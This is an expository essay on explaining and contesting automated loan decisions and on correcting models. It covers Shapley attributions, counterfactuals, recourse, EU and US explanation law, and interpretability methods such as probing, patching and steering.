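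This result counts considerably in favour of statistical relevance. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible ten-by-ten black-and-white images, too many to test individually. Under the theorem, one experiment per statistical group is enough, so this case needs only four. Chalupka and colleagues used this shortcut to label images by their effects, trained a small neural network on the labels, and used it to alter images as little as possible to change the behaviour. At first, about 40% of the alterations failed. After twenty rounds of testing alterations and retraining the network on the results, about 6% failed. The network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones.

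An overseer who has only addresses and decisions could save effort in the same way. Her statistical partition separates the more expensive postcodes from the cheaper ones. She takes random applications and replaces their postcodes with ones from the first group, then repeats this with the second. Half of the applications succeed each time, so she merges the groups and drops postcode from the explanation. If she had the model's complete input, the statistical and causal partitions would already agree for every input that actually occurs, because no hidden factor could affect both the input and the output.

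Experiments are also needed to measure the size of a cause's effect. Suppose a human loan officer, who has met the applicants, approves 90% of those with a guarantor and 10% of those without, but would approve 60% and 40% if guarantors were randomly assigned. Grouping applicants by either set of approval rates gives the same two groups, so there is nothing to merge, yet the guarantor doesn't cause three-quarters of the observed gap. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that a causal variable can keep predictive information that isn't causal, as it does here.

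Exact coincidences may be more common among AI systems than the theorem suggests, because people create them on purpose. Suppose a lender wants equal approval rates at its two branches. Applicants at the second branch earn more, so the lender penalises their applications until both branches approve 50%. An overseer who sees only the branch and the decision would put both branches in one group, although moving an application from the second branch to the first would improve its chances. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, note that the theorem is significant only if we accept its way of measuring how common different probabilities are. Near-coincidences matter too, because an overseer with a few hundred cases can't distinguish 50% from 51%.

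### Differences that matter to someone

Kinney and Watson mainly object that the causal partition ignores what people care about. In their example, it distinguishes Marlboro smokers from smokers of other brands because their chances of dying before 50 are 2.6% and 2.4%, respectively. It also treats death before 50 and death after 90 as one outcome, because smoking any brand, or not smoking, makes the two equally likely.

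They propose using the decision-maker's preferences to group outcomes and causes. Two outcomes belong together if she values them equally whichever cause she chooses, and two causes belong together if both give the highest expected utility or neither does. With the utilities they assign, not smoking is worth 1,947 units, smoking Marlboro about 1,772 and smoking another brand about 1,729. The brands therefore go in one group, and early death and late death go in separate groups. An analogous coarsening theorem holds for causes grouped this way.

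One could object that such a method only reflects the person's interests and reveals nothing about the system. Kinney and Watson reply that discovery always serves some goal. They reanalysed Pacific wind data in which Chalupka and colleagues had found four patterns. A decision-maker who wanted sea temperatures near 26°C needed to distinguish only one pattern from the rest, the westerly wind that brings El Niño.

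Their reply is reasonable for overseers, because different overseers ask different questions. Someone advising a refused applicant can ignore a change that raises the chance of approval by 0.1 percentage points, but an auditor looking at a million applications may need to count it. For advice, though, it is too crude to separate only the best option from all the rest. That doesn't help a smoker who won't quit to compare cigarette brands, or tell an applicant who can't make the best change to her application which change is second best.

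### Dividing credit among inputs

Many feature-attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to share winnings among players who cooperate. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for what the total gains when she joins. Since this can depend on the order, one averages over all possible orders. For M players,

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

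where the sum runs over the orders, S is the set of players who joined before i, and v(S) is what the players in S can earn together.

For a model, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S take the applicant's values. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the others. Observational Shapley values condition on the known inputs, so the rest follow the correlations in the data. Interventional Shapley values set the known inputs by hand and draw the rest from their usual distribution, regardless of what the known ones are:

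observational v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], and

interventional v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Suppose the first lender's model approves a high-income applicant from a more expensive postcode. The average output is 0.5 and hers is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between income and postcode. On the observational version, v is 1 for income alone, 0.9 for postcode alone and 1 for both. Postcode adds 0.4 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it gets the average, 0.2, and income gets the remaining 0.3. On the interventional version, postcode alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, so postcode gets 0 and income gets the full 0.5.

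Janzing and colleagues use a similar example, in which the unused input is an exact copy of the one the model reads, and observational values split the credit equally between the two. They conclude that the interventional version is the right one for explaining an algorithm. The developers of SHAP, a popular attribution package, had defined their scores observationally but approximated them with the interventional formula, which is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which in Janzing and colleagues' view meant replacing a correct method with an incorrect one.

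Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on weighted sums of features, where interventional values had smaller errors. These experiments can hardly settle the matter, because the researchers defined the correct attribution as each feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is what the interventional formula gives for such models.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the question. They trained a model to predict default from real loan records, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and replaced up to ten features, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. For their type of model, a feature's interventional value is the change in the prediction when that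 feature is set to its average, so the result was largely guaranteed. The experiment also measured only predicted risk, not whether applicants who made these changes would default less.

Observational values did better in their other test. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can easily keep the wrong one. Observational values divide the credit among the group, and ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. Interventional values gave a similar improvement when the model was a different kind of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes.

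Chen, Janizek and colleagues call interventional values true to the model and observational values true to the data. Being true to the data does not mean identifying causes in the world. In their simulation, the drug response depended only on the 40 genes and random noise. In the ice-cream shop, observational values would credit the people in shorts.

Observational credit for an unused input can still help an auditor find proxies. When Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, the index still received observational credit because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. Similarly, a model may depend on a protected characteristic through its correlates after the developer has removed the characteristic itself. The researchers add that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal such proxies.

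*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version for questions about the world. It sets the known inputs by intervention, as before, but lets the other features respond as they would in reality. The name is different because researchers already used "interventional" for values that ignore causal relations among the features. For the same approved applicant, the three versions give postcode these scores:

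| | Income shapes postcode | Postcode shapes income |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| Causal | 0 | 0.2 |

Only the causal version distinguishes the two towns, and calculating it requires knowing which town one is in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends naming the version when reporting Shapley values. An overseer who gets an unlabelled score of 0.2 for postcode can't tell whether the model used the postcode, whether where people live affects their incomes, or whether postcode and income are merely correlated.

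### Inputs that no applicant has

The main objection to interventional values is that they break real correlations and so test the model on impossible cases. Suppose the lender's system rejects any form that lists more years of work than the applicant's age. Mixing a 25-year-old's age with a 60-year-old's work history triggers this rule. The attributions for honest applicants would then partly reflect a rule that never applies to them. A related problem is that models that learn from data may behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and this behaviour may reveal little about their ordinary decisions.

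One reply draws on Janzing and colleagues' distinction between true features and inputs. No person can have that work history, but a form can list it, and if clerks sometimes mistype ages, the overseer may want to know about the rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that calculates the interventional quantity but fills in the other inputs only in realistic ways.

The compromise has a drawback when inputs always go together. If every high-income applicant lived in a more expensive postcode and every low-income applicant in a cheaper one, a model that used only income and a model that used only postcode would make the same decision in every real case. The overseer would have to submit an unrealistic form to find out which model the lender had. The difference would matter as soon as the lender opened a branch in a town where income and postcode weren't correlated.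 An overseer who wants to know which inputs a model uses therefore sometimes has to test unrealistic ones, though realistic inputs are better for describing how the model treats its usual applicants.

### Whether explanation always needs a causal model

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that disputes like the one over Shapley values persist because researchers neglect the causal model behind each question. Karimi sorts the questions into those about the data, the model and the decision. The paper proves that anyone who knew the true causal model could answer all of these questions, and that any other causal model gives at least one wrong answer.

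The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its premises. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches the true causal model's answer, and assumes that any two different models disagree about at least one of the questions. Karimi defends the theorems as an ideal to measure real methods against, much as statisticians compare classifiers with the best possible one. The theorems do not show that every question needs the full causal model, and Karimi grants that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases and anomalies.

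A better argument for causal explanations is that they are more likely to hold when conditions change, even if the causal model behind them is only approximate. Karimi argues that such a change usually affects only one causal mechanism and leaves the rest as they were. That is why the rule on income still worked in the lender's second town and the rule on postcode did not.

How hard it is to separate causes from correlates depends on the question. The lender has its model's code and can run it on any form, so hidden common causes don't prevent it from learning how the inputs affect the output. One of Karimi's examples of a question about the world is why most successful applicants are male. Testing the model could show whether it uses an applicant's sex, or something correlated with it. But if more men succeed because men in the town earn more, experiments on the model won't explain why they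 earn more.

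## Contesting a decision

To contest a decision, a person has to allege that something was wrong with it, and different allegations call for different explanations. A refused applicant could make at least four different allegations.

| What she alleges | Example | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | A clerk entered her in the low income band by mistake | Which entries the model used, and whether correcting this one changes the result |
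| The lender compared her with the wrong people | Borrowers who resemble her more closely usually repay | The group, its default rate and the lender's limit |
| A factor should not count | The model lowered her score because of her religion | Which factors affected the result |
| The result would have differed if something else had been true | With a guarantor, she would have got the loan | What the model does with the changed application |

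To make the first, third and fourth complaints, she needs to know what the model did with her application. A factor that merely correlates with refusal can lead her to contest the wrong thing, as postcode did at the first lender. The second complaint is different because the lender's own justification is a statistic.

### The wrong comparison group

A lender sorts applicants by income and occupation, and refuses everyone in a group if more than 15% of its past borrowers defaulted. It refuses one applicant because 180 of the 1,000 past borrowers in her group (18%) defaulted. She replies that rent records divide the group into borrowers with different default rates. Of the 600 who had paid their rent on time throughout the previous year, 48 (8%) defaulted, compared with 132 (33%) of the other 400. She has paid her rent on time, so by the lender's own limit she should get the loan.

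She argues that the lender didn't divide borrowers finely enough to reach Salmon's homogeneous partition. She doesn't have to show that paying rent on time causes people to repay loans, and both may simply reflect a steady income. The lender claimed only that people like her default too often, so she can answer that claim fully by showing more accurately which borrowers are like her.

An information score would undervalue her evidence. Within the group, rent records reduce the uncertainty about default only from 0.68 bits to 0.61, yet they reverse the decision for anyone who belongs with the 600. The decision depends on whether her default rate is above or below the lender's 15% limit. If the limit had been 20%, the lender would have approved the whole group, and the same records would have counted against anyone who belonged with the 400.

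The lender can respond by splitting the group of 600 further. Suppose that 100 of them had recently changed jobs and defaulted at 20%, while the other 500 defaulted at 5.6%. If the applicant has just changed jobs, she is over the limit again. Neither side can fairly stop at the split that suits it. Salmon's condition would require them to keep splitting, but in practice the groups soon become too small. A rate of 8% based on 600 borrowers has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 10%, but with 2 defaults among 25 borrowers, the interval is about 1% to 26%, which is too wide to show that her risk is below the limit. Anyone who searches through enough records will also find a favourable split by chance, so a fair test would use borrowers whose records weren't part of the search.

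She can make this complaint only if the lender tells her which group it put her in, that group's repayment record and where the limit is. This is close to what Salmon thought a full explanation should contain.

### Contrasts and counterfactuals

A contrastive explanation answers why one thing happened rather than another. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, quote the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that explaining why P happened rather than Q must involve citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The lender that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor refuses an applicant who has neither. If she asks why it refused her but approved her colleague, who earns the same but has a guarantor, the answer is that she has no guarantor. If she asks the same question about her brother, who has no guarantor but earns far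 more, the answer is her lower income.

Contrasts help an explainer decide which causes to leave out, though some philosophers doubt that they need their own theory. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review of psychological research which found that people usually want one or two causes chosen by contrast. Choosing the contrast also gives the explainer some power, since a lender that would rather not discuss guarantors can compare the applicant with her brother.

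A counterfactual explanation compares the application with an altered version of itself, as in "if you had earned €42,000, you would have got the loan". Wachter and others proposed finding the altered version by solving

min over c, max over λ of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x),

where x is the real application, c the altered one, f(c) the model's output for c, and T the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises any c that misses the target, and raising λ makes missing it more costly. The second term, d, measures how far c is from x, so that the search prefers small changes.

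Which alternative counts as nearest depends on how d measures distance. Suppose a lender gives one point for each €1,000 of income and four for each year in the current job, and approves applications with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €36,000 and has been in her job for two years has 44. She could reach 50 by earning €6,000 more or by staying in the job for another year and a half. Staying is the nearer alternative if d treats a year as equal to €1,000 of income, but earning more is nearer if d treats a year as equal to €10,000. Either change would get her approved, so the person who chose d has decided which one she hears about.

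Counterfactuals have an advantage over methods such as LIME, which give each feature a single weight. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow the example of a creature with six legs and four wings, which a person takes to be a bee. If told that it has three wings, the person would assume it had lost one. If told that it has two, they might decide it was a fly, and they would accept that it was a spider only if told that it had eight legs and no wings. A single weight for wings cannot represent all of these effects. A counterfactual avoids this approximation because one can run the model on the altered case and check the output.

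But a single true counterfactual can hide the grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose the lender's formula also deducts six points from women. A woman who earns €42,000 and has been in her job for two years would have 50 points without the deduction, and has 44 with it. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €6,000 more. She would then know how to get a loan next time, but not that she had grounds for a complaint.

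### Reasons that offer no recourse

Recourse is a change that an affected person can make to alter the decision. A list of the factors that counted against her can be correct without offering any recourse. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of a model that approves loans only for people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. In the paper's invented data, 40 of 160 people qualify, so the average output is 0.25. For a refused 65-year-old with little saved, the output is 0, and interventional Shapley values divide the 0.25 shortfall from the average equally between age and savings. This attribution is correct because the model uses both, but she could not get the loan by saving more, since she would still be over the age limit.

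Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by its responsiveness, the probability that a random change to that feature would produce the result the applicant wants:

μⱼ(x) = P(f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x)).

Here x is the application and Aⱼ(x) is the set of possible changes to feature j, including side effects such as getting older while building a longer account history. In a small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor can reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model approves her with two or none but refuses her with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it. The basic score treats every possible change as equally likely, so a high score doesn't mean that the change is easy, though a variant takes difficulty into account.

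They then tested the lists that lenders commonly send to people they refuse. For three public credit datasets, they trained models to predict repayment and listed up to four features with the highest scores from SHAP or LIME. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features:

| | Home-equity credit | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
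| Refused applicants who could reverse the result by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Those who would have to change two or more | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Those with no recourse | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP lists with no feature that works alone | 77.3% | 100% | 46.8% |
| LIME lists with no feature that works alone | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

The 77.3% figure partly reflects the applicants' situation. In the home-equity data, 59% of those refused had no single change that would work, so no list could have included one. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed at least one such change for just over half, and LIME for fewer than a fifth. The applicants' situation explains less of SHAP's failure in the German data, where nearly three-quarters of those refused had a single change that would work and SHAP never listed it. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, cut SHAP's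 failure rate to 65.1% in the German data but only to 70.3% in the home-equity data.

SHAP may still have been right about what affected the output, because a feature can lower a score a great deal even if changing it alone wouldn't reverse the decision. The researchers also ruled out only changes that were plainly impossible, so real applicants probably have fewer options than the table suggests.

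Even when changing a feature can reverse a decision, naming that feature can mislead someone who doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. In a further test with a more complex model, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

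When no change by the applicant would help, Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify the developer or a regulator. This would spare the 65-year-old from saving money to no purpose, but it would also hide from her that her age decided the outcome. She would need to know that to contest the decision, and an explanation that is useless for recourse can still be the best evidence for a complaint.

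### Changing the record or improving the condition

The applicant who had to earn less would not have become a better risk by doing so. Following advice to change an input may leave the underlying condition as it was, as when switching to direct debit raised the predicted chance of repaying but not the real one. Correcting a mistaken entry also leaves the condition unchanged, but it makes the record match that condition.

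The difference affects lenders as well as applicants. If the lender with the 15% limit announces that it now uses rent records, some people who would have missed a rent payment will borrow from relatives to avoid it. Suppose 100 of every 400 do so and still default on their loans at 33%. The group with good rent records then grows from 600 to 700, and its default rate rises from 8% to 11.6%. If all 400 do so, the rate rises to the overall 18%, and rent records no longer help the lender predict who will default.

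An overseer who advises a loan applicant needs to know what would make her more likely to repay, as well as what would change the decision, because a loan she can't repay will do her little good. Someone who only wants to contest the decision doesn't need to know what would make repayment more likely.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them in some circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

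The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court had found in 2019 that this information did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at its forecast.

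The Court of Justice of the EU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision. The Court added that a national court could accept a statement of how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

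A list of statistically relevant factors would not meet this standard. If the first lender cited postcode, it would be citing a factor it had not applied, however many bits postcode carried. A list of the factors the lender did use would be better, but the Austrian court's view of "equal weighting" suggests that a list alone is not enough. The requirement to show which data the lender used also guards against selective counterfactuals. It should reveal the six points deducted from women, which the remark about €6,000 of income conceals.

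The judgment also affects other complaints. The opening words of Article 15 give applicants the right to check whether their data are correct, regardless of how much the lender reveals about its logic. Complaints about comparison groups are more difficult because they involve other people's data. An expert in CK's case had recommended that the agency supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Court held that if an agency believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Someone who alleges that a lender used the wrong comparison group may have to rely on that procedure.

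Both articles still applied unchanged in late 2026. The European Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, with talks between the EU institutions still to come.

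The EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that a person makes based on a model's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, and that significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

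A short list of factors might qualify as "main elements", provided that the decision actually used them, which rules out an unused postcode. Article 86 doesn't mention changes that would have altered the result, so it may require less than the Court did in CK's case.

Article 14 of the Act concerns the overseer rather than the applicant. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. Statistical relevance can help overseers interpret the output, for instance by showing the groups for which the model is often wrong. To decide whether to override a particular refusal, the overseer also has to know what produced it.

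Neither article has much practical force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14, along with the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation about the proposed delay, said for the same reason that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover most systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, so a private lender that keeps its present model unchanged may never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

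In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to send an adverse-action notice giving their "principal reasons". According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically choose these reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME, and the federal consumer finance regulator recommends giving up to four. A list of factors comes closer to satisfying this rule than it does to satisfying any of the European ones. But a factor that played no part in a refusal was not a reason for it, even if it predicts refusals well, so it does not belong on the list. The notices are also supposed to help people detect discrimination, correct errors and find out how to get credit in future. The researchers' results suggest that a list can meet the formal requirement without showing people how to get credit.

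### Causes and legitimate reasons

An explanation can meet all these standards and correctly identify what caused the refusal without showing whether that cause was a legitimate reason. If the first lender's model used religion instead of income band, still with two equally common groups, religion would get the same scores that income had, including 1 bit of interventional information and an interventional Shapley value of 0.5 for an approved applicant. The new rule would be as invariant as the old one, and the counterfactual "if you had belonged to the other religion, you would have got the loan" would be true. No measure of causation distinguishes the ordinary model from the discriminatory one.

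Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions based on particularly sensitive data, such as religion, health or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest. Because of this norm, the same calculation on the same data can be lawful for an applicant who consented and unlawful for one who did not.

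A causal version of the norm, which would allow lenders to use only factors that cause people to repay or default, would exclude some acceptable factors and allow some objectionable ones. Rent records may be only a symptom of a steady income, yet few people would object to a lender that used them to approve someone. A serious illness can cause a person to miss repayments, but many people would object to a lender that refused them a loan because of it.

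Proxies make the problem harder. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explanation may name an acceptable feature, such as postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. For example, a lender's model might read only postcodes and refuse everyone from the cheaper ones, where 80% of applicants from an ethnic minority live, compared with 30% of other applicants. Changing an applicant's ethnicity in an experiment on the model would have no effect, because ethnicity isn't an input. The explanation "we refused you because of your postcode" is causally correct, but the best evidence for a complaint is the statistical fact that the model refuses 80% of the minority applicants and 30% of the others.

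That gap doesn't settle the complaint either. The lender may reply that people in the cheaper postcodes default more often, and the applicant may answer that income would predict default just as well with a smaller gap between the groups. They are then arguing about what the lender owes its applicants, and both sides use associations and causes as evidence. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, and want explanations that let people debate the justification. They also point out that an explainer can discourage a challenge by offering a reasonable-sounding basis for an unjustifiable decision.

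An overseer who handles a complaint about a decision needs both an account of what the model did and a rule about which reasons count. If she upholds the complaint, she can reverse the decision for this applicant, but the model will keep refusing other people for the same reason until someone changes it.

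## Correcting the model

The simplest correction is to override one output. To stop the error from recurring, an overseer has to change how people use the model, retrain it, or alter its internal workings. These corrections need different kinds of knowledge. The lender whose formula deducts six points from women illustrates this. It approves applications with at least 50 points.

| Correction | Example | What the overseer must know |
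|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Approve the woman who complained | The right decision in her case |
| Change the conditions of use | Have a loan officer review refused women with at least 44 points | Which groups of cases the model often gets wrong |
| Retrain on corrected examples | Train a new model on past applications, with the wrongful refusals put right | The right decisions in many varied cases |
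| Change an internal component | Delete the deduction | Which component causes the error, and what else depends on it |

Statistical relevance is enough for changing the conditions of use. If an auditor finds that most wrongful refusals involve women who scored at least 44, she can send those cases to a loan officer without knowing that the formula contains a deduction. But she has to keep checking, because the pattern of errors can shift when the applicants change.

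Retraining can also work without explaining the mechanism. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on pairs of true and false answers to questions that people often get wrong. The training adjusted weights, the numbers that a network learns, throughout the model's attention layers, so nobody had to specify where the model represented truth. Afterwards, automated graders gave its answers close to the maximum score for being truthful and informative.

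Knowing the cause still helps the overseer choose examples. If every corrected application came from the lender's head office, the new model could fit them all by learning to drop the deduction only for that office. She can guard against this by including applications from other branches and testing the new model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

A six-point deduction is easy to find in a short formula, but in a neural network the overseer must first work out which of many thousands of components to change. Information scores can mislead her about this.

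### Two units that carry the same bit

A neural network computes its output through layers of units. Each unit calculates a number, called its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. Suppose a tiny network has an input that is on half the time. Units 1 and 2 both copy the input, but the output copies unit 1 and nothing uses unit 2's activation.

Each unit carries one bit of information about the output, the maximum possible, so an overseer who sees either unit can predict the output every time. But switching off unit 1 turns the output off, while switching off unit 2 leaves the output unchanged. A repair to unit 2 would therefore fail, even though unit 2 has a perfect information score.

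Screening off doesn't solve the problem. Income screened off postcode because the two sometimes diverged, so an observer could see which one the decisions followed. Units 1 and 2 never diverge in normal operation, so neither screens off the other, and the overseer has to intervene, not just observe, to find out which one the output depends on.

We can change the network so that the output is on if either unit is on. When the input is on, both units are on, so switching off just one changes nothing. An overseer who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, just as she would have missed the high income and the guarantor when either was enough for a loan. To find their effect, she would have to switch off both together, or wait until the input was off and switch one on, which would turn the output on. Causal information gain averages over setting a unit on and setting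 it off, and gives each unit half a bit.

### Probing, patching and steering

Researchers use probing to find out whether a network's activations contain information about a concept. They run the network on labelled inputs, such as patients' messages marked urgent or routine, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from those activations, and test it on messages it has not seen. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If a linear probe is accurate, the layer contains information about the label that a linear classifier can use. This doesn't show that the network itself uses that information. In the tiny network, for example, a probe would work perfectly on unit 2.

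Patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another and measures what happens to the output. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing, which looks for the places where a language model holds a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
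2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one chosen place and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

If the probability rose to 0.462, restoring that place would have recovered half the loss. In practice, Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring layers at once.

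In the either-unit network, the units a patching test identifies depend on the direction of the patch. Copying an "on" activation into a run where the input is off turns the output on, so this test identifies both units. Copying an "off" activation into a run where the input is on identifies neither.

Steering adds to the activations instead of replacing them. To steer a model towards treating messages as urgent, researchers can subtract the average activations for routine messages from the average for urgent ones. They then add a multiple of this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it runs.

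Patching and steering are interventions, so they can distinguish unit 1 from unit 2, but they can still miss causes when researchers change too little at once. In one experiment in *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer of a language model changed what probes found at that layer, but the effect disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. *Stories in Space* attributes the difference to self-repair, in which later layers undo a change.

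### Whether the location of information shows where to intervene

Much early work on editing models assumed that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, then used the editing method ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

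At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. They also tried a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing helped predict success there, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

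An edit can succeed even if it is made somewhere other than where the fact is stored, because it only has to alter the signal at some point between there and the output. Suppose one clerk at the lender keeps the income records, a second copies the income band onto each application, and a third reads the application and decides. The first clerk holds the information, but changing what the second one writes will also change the decision.

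Wang and Veitch also tested whether a successful change shows that researchers had found the right place in the model. Their model had 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Following an earlier method, they used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Ordinary steering vectors worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones, which seemed to confirm that the probes had located truthfulness.

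Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each set of heads, using the same kind of training as before but changing only the chosen heads. The random heads now did as well as those chosen for high probe accuracy, and both sets did about as well as training across all the attention layers. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The earlier difference between the sets therefore came from using a weak edit, which happened to work better on heads with high probe accuracy.

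These results concern one behaviour in one model, and the probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, the results show why an overseer who changes a component and sees the error stop should try comparable changes elsewhere before concluding that this component was responsible.

### Information that doesn't lead to a repair

Several studies from 2026 found errors that probes could detect but interventions could rarely correct. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 cases, each a description of a patient or a message from one. Of these, 144 involved a hazard that needed attention. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the hazards, yet a probe of its activations had a 98.2% chance of giving a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case.

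Basu and colleagues tried to use this internal information to correct the missed cases. One method used sparse features, which come from a second network trained to describe activations as a combination of a few items from a large set. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the 20 strongest to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. A second method, a form of patching, moved activations from the pattern typical of missed hazards towards that of caught ones. A third steered the model with a similar vector at another layer.

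| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected, of 79 | Caught hazards lost, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 0 | 0 |
| Patching | 6 | 6 |
| Steering, standard strength | 5 | 5 |
| Steering, ten times as strong | 19 | 4 |

At standard strength, the steering vector corrected five missed hazards, but a random vector corrected seven, so the five corrections are no evidence that the steering vector worked. A stronger version of it helped but left three-quarters of the errors uncorrected.

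The contrast between knowledge and action may be smaller than it looks. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patients' messages. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would still score about 83%, so some of the 98.2% may reflect writing style. The sparse-feature result is also weak evidence against sparse features in general. The second network was trained on only 400 cases and used an average of 1,455 features at a time, which is not very sparse. Random features had no effect either, so this set of features may have been a poor tool for changing the model.

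Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, investigated why a detectable error might be hard to correct, using medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and accuracy barely changed. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002.

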